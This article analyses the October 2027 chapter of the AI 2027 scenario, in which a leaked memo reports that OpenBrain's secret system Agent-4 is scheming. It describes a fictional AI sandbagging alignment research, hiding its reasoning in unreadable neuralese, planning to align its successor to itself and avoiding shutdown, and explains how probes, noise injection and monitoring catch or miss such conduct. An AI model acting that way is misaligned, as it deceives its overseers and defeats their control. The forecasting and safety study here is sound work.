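# AI 2027's forecast of a leaked misalignment memo in October 2027

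## The AI 2027 scenario and the evidence in the memo

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast of how artificial intelligence might develop, told month by month as a story. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published it on 3 April 2025. In the chapter for October 2027, a whistleblower gives the New York Times an internal memo from the leading American AI company. In the memo, the company's own safety researchers explain why they think its newest AI, a system the public has never heard of, is working against the company. As of December 2026, the forecast is still open.

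### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, he called for more transparency from the top AI companies when he left. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a blog post predicting what AI would look like by 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander thought the post had held up remarkably well, though it predicted American chip export controls in mid-2024 (they came in late 2022) and a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

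Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, wrote the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, joined some months later, and Romeo Dean handled the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more readable.

The authors first wrote the period from the present to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next and writing that until they reached an ending. They threw the draft away and started again several times. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI informed their guesses, as did comments from more than 100 people and about 25 wargames, in which a group spends four hours acting out the arrival of very capable AI.

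Each step is therefore a best guess given everything before it, but the full sequence can still be unlikely. If a story has six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 12% chance of happening.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland separated the scenario's main points from its details. The team tried to write down what it thought most likely on misalignment and government involvement, but settled for plausible details. He also explained why the team did not pick the likeliest event for every month. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a forecaster using that method would always leave it out, even though it has about a 60% chance of happening at least once over the 30 months from April 2025 to October 2027. Lifland suspects the team included too few such events. A leak to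 one particular newspaper in one particular month is surely one of the details.

The memo also comes late in the scenario, in October 2027. The wargames begin at the scenario's April 2027 because the AI Futures Project considers that the last period "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

### The most likely year and the median year

The year in the title is easy to misread. It was the authors' mode, the single most likely date. A median is the date with even odds of the event coming before or after it, and the authors' medians were later. An invented forecast shows how the two come apart:

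| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of having arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 or later | 45%, thinly spread | 100% |

The mode here is 2027, the single year with the highest probability. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A forecaster with these numbers can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds at better than two to one that the event will not have happened by the end of that year.

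October 2027 was an early date even for the people who chose it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their April 2025 median forecasts for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, though both have moved since. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the writing began. Astral Codex Ten explained that the story's dates stayed the same because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, the year he considered most likely, and because changing them would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the result as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

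### OpenBrain and its AI systems

The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, which the authors invented to avoid singling out a real firm. Its Chinese counterpart is DeepCent. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's systems, Agent-2, in February 2027, and by autumn DeepCent is only two months behind.

Agent-3, which OpenBrain builds in March 2027, writes code better than the best human programmers. Agent-4 follows in September. A single copy of Agent-4 running at human speed is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, so each copy does roughly a year of work every week.

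In AI 2027, research as a whole also speeds up about 50 times, meaning that OpenBrain improves its methods as much in a week as human researchers alone would in a year. That speedup is rather modest for so much labour, since 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as about 15 million people. Computing power limits progress because research requires experiments, and OpenBrain does not have enough chips to run all the experiments that Agent-4 could design.

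The leak has its impact in AI 2027 because OpenBrain has kept Agent-4 to itself and the public does not know the system exists. This secrecy relies on the assumption that one company has a clear lead. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors made that assumption because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they started drafting. He now expects a closer race, which would probably narrow the gap between what a company has in-house and what the public can see.

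Another assumption limits the kind of evidence the memo can contain. From Agent-3 onward, OpenBrain's systems do much of their reasoning in neuralese, long lists of numbers that pass from one step of the computation to the next in place of written English. A word or word-fragment carries about 17 bits of information, and neuralese might carry a thousand times more. People cannot read it, and Agent-3 cannot read Agent-4's. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander treats this as a turning point, because a company whose AIs reason in English can have a weaker AI read their reasoning and look for plots. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the AIs that first automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more hopeful.

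### Why training leaves Agent-4 misaligned

Misalignment means that an AI has goals other than those its developers tried to give it. OpenBrain writes the goals and rules it wants in a document called the Spec and trains each system to follow it. Engineers cannot write goals directly into a neural network, so they set it tasks, score the results, and adjust the network to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

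In AI 2027, most of Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks, and a small part rewards honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the scoring process cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that merely looks honest. AI 2027 argues that a system that succeeds at tasks and looks honest will therefore score at least as well as one that is honest, and better whenever honesty would hinder the task. It compares the resulting system to a chief executive who wants profit and complies with regulations only as far as he must.

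*AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, describes a real and much simpler case (Kokotajlo, 2025). Researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, and during training the cheese was always near the top right. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. Getting the cheese and going to the top right had earned the same scores throughout training, so scoring could not distinguish the intended goal from the accidental one.

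Agent-4's accidental goals are things that help with almost any task, such as gaining knowledge and resources. AI 2027 summarises them as a drive to keep doing AI research, keep growing in influence and avoid being shut down. In the scenario, the models become misaligned gradually. Agent-2 is mostly aligned but tends to flatter. Agent-3 does what looks good to its overseers, which is often different from what is good, but it does not plot. Agent-4 does plot, and its copies collectively pursue aims that they recognise as different from OpenBrain's. It does not try to escape, because staying put gives it the job of designing the next system, Agent-5, which it means to align to itself.

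The forecasters were not very sure of all this. Kokotajlo published each author's estimate of the chance that a given kind of goal would feature prominently in an AI at the level of Agent-3. The columns add up to more than 100% because several kinds can feature at once.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals as written down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| The goals the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
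| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Scoring well in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Stand-ins such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |

These are large disagreements for coauthors. Lifland told AXRP that alignment was probably among the hardest things to predict, that Agent-4 was misaligned in the scenario largely because that was the team's median view going in, and that he is "generally confused" about the odds. The maze experiment shows that training can instil the wrong goal, but not that the goal would lead a system to scheme against its makers, which is the authors' judgment.

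### What the researchers find

AI 2027 states that Agent-4 is scheming, but OpenBrain's researchers in the scenario have to infer it, partly from their own experiments and partly from Agent-3, whose job is to test and monitor Agent-4.

The strangest finding is that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks (research into keeping AIs to their intended goals) when Agent-3 adds random noise to them, though they do not improve on most other tasks. Random noise should not improve a system. One explanation is that Agent-4 was using some of its ability to sabotage its work on the alignment tasks, and the noise interfered with the sabotage. Adding noise is one of several methods that real researchers have designed to catch an AI underperforming on purpose.

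More evidence comes from probes, detectors that read a network's internal activity much as an EEG reads a brain's. OpenBrain has trained them on many examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against people, and they keep flagging thoughts of deception and AI takeover in Agent-4. The flags appear even when Agent-4 is working on something other than alignment research. Flags during alignment research alone would be weak evidence, because that work requires thinking about deception.

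The safety team has also built deliberately misaligned test models to see whether its methods can detect and fix misalignment. The methods don't do so reliably. If Agent-4 were scheming, it could have continued throughout its training without anyone noticing. This is no evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, but it means the company can no longer take reassurance from good test results. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, has also produced some warning signs.

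The less worried people at OpenBrain respond that probes and red-teaming both produce false positives, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm inside secure data centres with Agent-3 monitoring it.

Much of the dispute is about how often the alarms would go off if Agent-4 were harmless, which nobody at OpenBrain knows. To use invented figures, suppose a researcher initially sees a 20% chance that Agent-4 is scheming, and that a scheming system would set off the alarms 90% of the time. The alarms should raise the researcher's estimate to about 82% if a harmless system would set them off only 5% of the time, but to only about 33% if it would set them off 45% of the time.

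The sceptics' point about false positives is fair, but it does not explain the noise result. They can explain that only by saying that AI systems are often odd, and that some prompts give better results than others for no visible reason. Their trust in monitoring seems less justified, because although Agent-3 checks every line of code, Agent-4 is much more capable and OpenBrain has put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

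AI 2027 calls the evidence circumstantial because there is "no smoking gun" to prove that Agent-4 is plotting. Any one of the anomalies could pass for ordinary strangeness, but the pattern leads the researchers to write and circulate their memo. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote that such scheming could very plausibly go undetected. Their forecast therefore depends on the safety team finding enough evidence to be frightened but not enough to settle the argument.

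### The request to stop

In a series of tense meetings, the safety team asks OpenBrain's leaders to put Agent-4 "on ice" while the team runs more tests. The team wants OpenBrain to go back to Agent-3 and have it design a replacement that people could understand and trust, even if the replacement was less capable.

If OpenBrain paused Agent-4, it would lose up to four years of ordinary research progress each month, because research is moving at 50 times the human pace. DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they have only circumstantial evidence, and they fear that pausing alone could give China the lead in AI and, with it, control over the future. Agent-4 is still running when the memo reaches the press in October.

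## The leak, the backlash and the government's response in the scenario

By October 2027, OpenBrain has already tried to get rid of potential whistleblowers. In May, its contract with the Department of Defense gives everyone working on its models two months to get a security clearance. Most get one quickly, but OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-Americans, some people with suspect political views, and some AI safety sympathisers, who it fears might talk to outsiders. In August the White House wiretaps employees to protect the company's research secrets, and catches the last Chinese spy.

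A whistleblower leaks the memo, but AI 2027 never identifies the person or explains how the document leaves the company. There would be few suspects, since only about ten experienced alignment researchers have access to OpenBrain's secret systems. Agent-4 also monitors the company's network for suspicious traffic and has a strong motive to block this document. A printed copy would avoid that monitoring, so the missing explanation is a small gap in the story, but the whistleblower still has to get past much better defences than most leakers face.

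### What the article reveals

The New York Times runs the story under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". Besides the safety team's evidence, the article cites test results showing that the AI is extremely capable at bioweapons work and persuasion and could automate most white-collar jobs.

Americans in the scenario already know that AI is powerful. In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. Americans also already dislike the company. Only 25% approve of it while 60% disapprove, and its rating is still falling in August. In October, they learn that OpenBrain has a much stronger AI in-house and that some of the company's own researchers don't trust it.

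A massive backlash follows, amplified by Chinese and Russian propaganda bots that have been trying for years to turn Americans against AI. The tech industry and the intelligence agencies reply that there is an arms race, that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and that America has to get there first. Congress is unconvinced and subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority.

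In the scenario, some critics of AI fear misalignment or dangerous capabilities, and others worry about jobs. By October 2027, AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, though it has also created new ones. Unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year and is well within its historical range, so the backlash doesn't depend on an economic crisis. In a poll, 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem facing the country.

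America's allies are angry for a different reason. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British never saw the models it kept in-house. In August the White House gave its closest intelligence partners limited access to some copies of Agent-3, but Agent-4 made that model obsolete a month later. European leaders now accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them, and China would benefit from a pause because it is losing the race.

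### The government moves in

The White House was nervous before the article came out, because AI progress had surprised it repeatedly over the past year. The memo makes it worry that the AI is misaligned. Its other two worries, which don't come from the memo, are that a private company whose aims may differ from the country's is gaining too much power and that people will lose their jobs.

The government responds by amending its existing contract with OpenBrain, which avoids the need for a new law. The amended contract creates the Oversight Committee, where several government employees join the company's leaders in managing OpenBrain. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests from employees. The White House then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established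 oversight.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and that the whole project depends on it. They say there is a serious chance that AI will take over if OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4.

Other researchers and executives repeat the objections from September that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is close behind. They think America would lose its lead by slowing down unless it sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme and unlikely to them. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which the company gives Agent-4 more safety training, monitors it more closely, and continues at nearly full speed.

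The moderate-sounding compromise of more training assumes that OpenBrain can tell whether the training has worked. That is the question in dispute, and the safety team's own experiments suggest that OpenBrain can't tell.

### The two votes

The scenario splits at the committee's decision, and readers choose which ending to follow.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. As planned, Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4, and the United States rejects China's offer of a treaty to pause. In 2030, misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

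In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts and brings in several dozen outside researchers. It catches the isolated copies telling contradictory lies and shuts Agent-4 down. It then rebuilds from older models that reason in readable English. Humans stay in control, although a very small group controls the AIs.

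If two of the ten members changed their minds, one result would become the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation, then looked for the most likely way for humans to keep control from the same starting point, so the close split does not mean they consider the endings equally likely. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, goes further in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* and considers the race ending the only realistic one.

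The shutdown is a weak point in the hopeful version, because Agent-4 runs much of the company and its cybersecurity yet lets OpenBrain switch it off. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, acknowledges that Agent-4 plausibly would not "go down without a fight".

The authors prefer the vote to slow down, but they don't endorse everything that follows it. They promised separate policy recommendations, which came in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants the major powers to agree on a verified slowdown, so that AI development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, OpenBrain pauses briefly and then resumes racing China.

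### What the leak changes

AI safety researchers call an event a *warning shot* if it reveals a danger from AI while there is still time to respond. The leak is a warning shot in this sense, but it does little to determine the outcome, since both of the scenario's endings follow it.

The leak changes who makes the decision. In September the safety team could appeal only to OpenBrain's leaders. In October it can put its case to a committee that includes government officials, with Congress and the public watching. In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote partly to "immense public pressure", which could not have existed without the leak. The leak also affects the 2028 election campaign in that ending. In March the committee gives both political parties equal access to its best AI for the campaign, partly because members fear that someone might blow the whistle otherwise.

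The leak adds no evidence against Agent-4, and DeepCent is still as close behind OpenBrain as before. Government officials are also not necessarily more cautious than executives. The White House has spent the summer trying to win the race with China, and it joins OpenBrain's management partly to make sure the company serves American interests. An official with that aim could easily vote to continue using Agent-4.

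The vote also affects what evidence emerges afterwards, so a committee that waits for conclusive evidence before slowing down may never see any. When OpenBrain slows down, its researchers have time to question isolated copies of Agent-4, and they get the proof that the memo lacked. When it continues, quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. The alignment team in AI 2027 keeps writing urgent memos, but the company is already ignoring a large pile of them.

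Speaking with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo said he expected warning signs of this kind, while Scott Alexander expected people to explain each one away. Alexander said that ten years earlier, people would have called a lying AI a clear sign of trouble, but that AIs now lie all the time and everybody treats it as a quirk of training. He admitted to reacting the same way. On this view, a leaked memo might make the national news, but the company might train the behaviour away and the public might move on.

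In the race ending, the public moves on from the backlash within two months, which is one of the less convincing turns in the story. The 2027 holiday season is a time of "incredible optimism", with a booming economy and friendlier politics. Some recovery makes sense, since Agent-5 is very good at politics and its products are popular. But Congress has only just issued its subpoenas, and a fifth of the country was naming AI as its biggest problem.

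### Seven claims to check

The October chapter contains at least seven separate predictions, and some could come true without the others.

| Claim | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| A company has a secret AI about as capable as Agent-4 | Internal records, testimony, or a later release that shows when the system was running |
| Insiders find evidence that it is misaligned | Test results or internal messages from the time |
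| A document with that evidence reaches the press | An article that quotes or reproduces it |
| The public first learns of the system this way | No earlier announcement or news report about the system |
| 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem | A national poll that asks for the country's most important problem |
| Congress issues subpoenas over the affair | The subpoenas themselves, or confirmation from Congress or the recipients |
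| The government joins the company's management | A contract, law or announcement that gives officials a formal say |

The polling claim is the most precise. The October chapter doesn't name a pollster, but a footnote in the slowdown ending refers to Gallup's poll on the biggest problem facing the country, which AI tops for the first time, at 20%. The share and the ranking are separate tests, because AI could reach 20% and still rank behind the economy, or rank first with a smaller share.

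Outsiders will find the first two claims much harder to check. Without a leak, the public may not know whether a company had a secret system or whether its staff were worried about it. October 2027 would look the same from outside if the AI behaved well, if it schemed and nobody noticed, or if researchers noticed and kept quiet. The absence of a leak would count against the prediction of one, but it would be much weaker evidence about the danger the memo describes.

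### The odds of the whole sequence

The October chapter gives no probability for the leak. The closest figure is Alexander's one-in-five chance, which covers only the speed of events. The numbers below are invented to show how quickly the combined probability falls. Each percentage in the middle column assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

| Step | Illustrative chance | Chance of getting this far |
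|---|---|---|
| A company has a secret AI like Agent-4 by October 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| Insiders find evidence of misalignment | 50% | 7.5% |
| A document with the evidence reaches the press | 50% | 3.75% |
| The public first learns of the system this way | 50% | about 1.9% |
| The government joins the company's management | 40% | 0.75% |

No single step is wildly improbable, but the whole sequence has a probability of 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0075, or 0.75%. Doubling the first figure to 30% would raise the total to just 1.5%. Also requiring the poll result, the subpoenas or publication in the New York Times could only lower it. If the Times had a one-in-four chance of getting the story, the total would fall from 0.75% to about 0.19%.

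The steps also influence each other, so multiplying separate estimates of each one would be a mistake. For example, alarming evidence makes a leak more likely because more people have a reason to risk their careers.

A looser version of the forecast is much more likely. It would require only that some leading company has an AI this capable by the end of 2030, that insiders find evidence of misalignment, and that the evidence leaks to the press. If we illustrate with chances of 60%, 70% and 60% for these steps, the chance of all three is about 25%, more than 30 times the figure for the exact sequence. A reader can therefore find the broad idea quite plausible and still think the October 2027 chapter is very unlikely to happen as written.

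### Hit, partial hit or miss

It makes sense to allow some leeway on the exact month. When Kokotajlo talked to Patel in the month the scenario came out, he called the discovery of Agent-4's misalignment the "August 2027 alignment crisis", though AI 2027 puts it in September. Six months either side of October 2027, from April 2027 to April 2028, would be reasonable.

For the forecast to count as correct, a major news outlet would have to publish, within that window, an internal document in which a leading AI company's own staff present evidence that a system unknown to the public is working against the company. The government would then have to take a formal role in managing the company within about six months. It shouldn't matter which outlet publishes the document.

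The forecast would be partly right if someone leaked insiders' evidence that an advanced AI is working against its developer, but other details differed. For example, the system might already be on sale, the leak might come in 2029, or Congress might hold hearings without any official joining the company's management. If a company published such evidence itself, that would support the claim that insiders find misalignment but count against the claims about secrecy and a leak.

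The exact version of the forecast fails if no such leak happens by the end of April 2028, and the looser version if none happens by the end of 2030. A leak about something else, such as poor security or rushed testing, would not count, even if it caused a scandal and led to new laws.

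## How commentators judged the forecast, and how its date moved

Commentators argued at length about AI 2027, but hardly any disputed that an insider might leak a memo. The idea was plausible by April 2025 because employees of real AI companies, including Kokotajlo, had already asked for the right to go public with confidential warnings.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Four of the five current employees signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said that employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but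 that confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to outsiders.

Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had already faced a milder version of his fictional whistleblower's choice. When he left OpenAI, he risked nearly $2 million in earned equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

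The signatories asked companies to drop such promises, set up anonymous channels for concerns, and tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The leak in AI 2027 comes close to meeting that condition, because the safety team has already taken its worries to OpenBrain's leaders and Agent-4 is still running.

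The signatories accepted that companies need to protect trade secrets. One of them, Saunders, distinguished in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* between information that would help a competitor copy a system and other confidential material, such as internal discussions. Most of the memo would be the second kind, although a description of how the probes work might be the first.

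### What the law would protect

American law gave a whistleblower at an AI company little protection in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that private-sector protections generally depend on specific kinds of wrongdoing. Those protections may not apply to the leak in the forecast, because running an AI that might be scheming is not obviously illegal.

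The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. The bill would bar companies from punishing current or former employees or contractors who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed. Someone who won a case would get their job back, damages and double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights.

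An OpenBrain researcher who took the memo to a member of Congress would have a good case under this bill. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, but the researcher would not have to prove that it was scheming. The bill may not cover a researcher who took the memo to the New York Times, because it protects disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the person's own superiors but does not list the press. It also protects only lawful acts, which could exclude a leaker who had a security clearance and passed on classified material.

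S.1792 has moved slowly. In May 2026, BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, still listed the bill's referral to committee a year earlier as the last action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were still discussing both versions as proposals.

California already has a law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. It protects safety warnings only when the risk is "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An AI takeover would easily exceed that threshold, but eligibility might be an obstacle. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess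 or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which should include OpenBrain's alignment researchers but perhaps not an engineer who came across their memo. Like the Senate bill, it protects reports to authorities and managers but not leaks to newspapers.

SB 53 may not last until October 2027 in its present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years, and a Senate draft from September 2026 would override them too.

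Better whistleblower protection might make this forecast less likely to come true. If an employee can safely take a memo to Congress, the public may first hear about it at a hearing or in a regulator's report rather than through a leak to a newspaper.

### Max Harms on October 2027

In April 2025, Max Harms wrote the most detailed review that covers October 2027, for a MIRI series in which each author speaks only for himself. He went through AI 2027 month by month and said where he expected something different.

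| Subject | AI 2027 | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of Agent-4 | September 2027 | Somewhat later, because of supply problems around Taiwan and other bottlenecks |
| The race | OpenBrain is clearly ahead | No clear front-runner, and China may be level or leading |
| Secrecy | The public has never heard of Agent-4 | Companies release their best systems, or their staff talk about them |
| Response to the leak | A massive backlash | "Very Serious People" call the Times hyperbolic |
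| 20% name AI as the top problem | Part of the backlash | Most people still don't take AI seriously |
| Why the government steps in | Fear of misalignment, of OpenBrain's power and of job losses | Reports that China is in the lead |

Harms responds to the leak and its headline with "Sure," but doubts that it would matter much. He expects OpenBrain's public relations department to dispute the story, President Trump to do something that distracts everyone, and the need to beat China to remain a winning argument. He also expects the warning signs to be ambiguous and company leaders to get used to ignoring them. By August 2027, in his version, several AIs have already tried to escape their data centres or lied to their operators, and almost nobody except alignment researchers cares. A memo about one more suspicious AI would then shock people much less.

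His doubts about secrecy are a stronger objection to the forecast. He argues that companies need to show off their models to attract talent and investors, and that employees and chief executives love to talk about success. If he is right, a memo could reach the press exactly as AI 2027 describes, but the public might already know about the system.

The policy writer Anton Leicht made a related argument that investors and governments would not keep supporting AI companies without successful public products. In a roundup of reactions, Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the period of explosive progress would last only about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors happy for that long. This is a reasonable answer about money, but it does not address gossip. Their story depends on hundreds of people keeping quiet about the most exciting thing they have ever worked on, whether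 willingly or for fear of the government's wiretaps.

Harms seems to be wrong about the poll. If 20% named AI as the top problem, the other 80% would include many people who were very worried about AI but told Gallup that something else, such as the economy, was a bigger problem. In the same roundup, Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out that only 1% had named climate change the month before. They expected AI to reach only 4% in 2027 after the public learned that it could hack autonomously, partly because its most frightening abilities would still be secret. An increase from 4% to 20% would be very large.

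Harms is closer to AI 2027 on the government's response. He finds both an Oversight Committee and a contract giving the Defense Department strict control plausible, and he agrees that employees' loyalty to their company would get in the way. But he expects fear of China to start the process, so he thinks the committee could form without a leak. Anyone scoring the forecast should therefore check both whether the government stepped in and why.

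### His bet on Congress

Harms offered an even bet that Congress would pass no serious law on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) within 30 months, a period that ends in October 2027.

Congress was much busier with AI by late 2026 than his offer might suggest. In July, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill to require audits and transparency reports from the leading developers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cited people close to the Senate talks who said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely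 motivated the bill. If they are right, an insider can influence Congress without leaking a document.

These were still bills and drafts, and Harms wins the bet if Congress passes none of them in time. He would presumably lose if a law included a power to block models. A law requiring only audits and transparency reports would probably lead to a dispute over whether it counted as "serious".

However, the bet is a poor test of AI 2027, because Harms could win even if every event in the chapter happened. In the scenario's October, Congress issues subpoenas and the White House amends a contract, but nobody passes a law.

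A new law could also change the story. If the government could already order a company to stop using a dangerous model, it would have less need to negotiate its way into the company's management. But a power to block releases would not affect Agent-4, which OpenBrain uses only in-house.

### Would Agent-4 let this happen?

Harms also objected that Agent-4 would foresee a shutdown and prepare for it. Kokotajlo replied that if OpenBrain caught Agent-4 trying to escape, the crackdown would be harsher than anything it would face by staying.

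The computer engineer Wei Dai pressed the same point in more detail. Agent-4 knows the methods that researchers use to detect misalignment, and it watches the company's network. It should therefore see that the researchers are on to it well before the committee votes. Kokotajlo and colleagues printed Kokotajlo's answer, in which he called this a good objection that he had considered while writing. He offered several ways to make sense of the story:

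- Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research and much worse at corporate politics.
- The committee might make its decision out of Agent-4's sight and act before Agent-4 could respond.
- An escape while the researchers were still collecting evidence would have been extremely risky.

He added that if Agent-4 is good at politics, the result is the race ending, so readers could take the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

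These answers explain fairly well why Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. They are less convincing about the memo, because Agent-4 has safer options than escape. It could offer OpenBrain's leaders an innocent explanation for the noise results, or propose a new monitoring scheme before anyone asked for one. If it did this well, the researchers might have too little evidence for a memo, or their colleagues might have no reason to believe it. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario about competing superhuman AIs, Agent-4 does resist.

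### What the other critics argued about

Most reviewers did not discuss the events forecast for October 2027. The roundup by Kokotajlo and colleagues covers about a dozen responses from the first weeks, in which no reviewer disputes the leak itself. The technology writer Azeem Azhar worried that tariffs would raise the cost of a leading data centre by 15–17%, which the authors thought might delay the forecast events by a few months. The programmer Steve Newman argued that a single bottleneck anywhere in AI research would ruin the forecast, which requires a speedup of roughly 250 times to fit a century of ordinary progress into a year or less. Peter Johnson complained that the forecast's timeline model would produce artificial general intelligence within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus".

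Readers on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog argued mostly about electricity, factories and weapons. One of them suggested a route to government oversight that doesn't require a whistleblower. If a recession made OpenBrain's investors impatient, they might force it to sell Agent-2 widely instead of spending its computing power on research, and the public might react strongly enough to bring in regulation.

The critics' silence about the leak is weak evidence that they found it likely, because someone who thinks Agent-4 is decades away has no reason to discuss how a leak about it would reach the press. Harms's view is more informative because he accepted most of the premises and still expected October 2027 to go differently.

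### The money on the table

The authors invited sceptics to bet against them and soon confirmed two bets. Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, bet $100 at even odds that no AI would become a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. In the scenario, an AI reaches that level in March 2027.

The other bet, with the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, covers the scenario as a whole. Kulveit will pay the authors $800 if AI 2027 proves as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post, and they will pay him $100 if it doesn't. The judges will come from a list that includes Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AIs available at the time, and they will assess the scenario as of April 2028.

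If *p* is the chance that the scenario does well enough to win the bet, the authors' expected gain in dollars is 800*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 900*p* − 100, which is positive when *p* is more than one in nine. The bet therefore makes sense even for people who think their scenario will probably lose. The colleague who wrote it up complained, perhaps jokingly, that they were "basically giving money away to Jan".

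The April 2028 date lets the leak happen up to six months late and still count. But the judges will compare two long documents, and the leak is one event among many in one of them, so AI 2027 could win or lose whether or not the leak happens. The authors said they would prefer conditional bets, which pay out only if AI progress explodes in 2027 or 2028 as they predict. A conditional bet that an insider's evidence of misalignment would reach the press by a fixed date would test this forecast much better than either of the bets they confirmed. It would also distinguish Harms, who accepts the leak, from people who simply doubt the timeline.

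### How the date moved

The authors began to revise their dates within months. In July 2025 they added a note that moved their median about a year and a half later. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a clarification to the scenario's introduction "to prevent misunderstandings", repeating that 2027 had been their mode, not their median.

Unlike the July note, the clarification did not change the authors' forecast. In April, Harms had predicted the confusion. He expected that some unlikely event would cause a delay and that people would then call the scenario too fast, and he wished the authors had warned about this more prominently. The prediction markets he checked looked much like the authors' forecast, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a midpoint in 2031.

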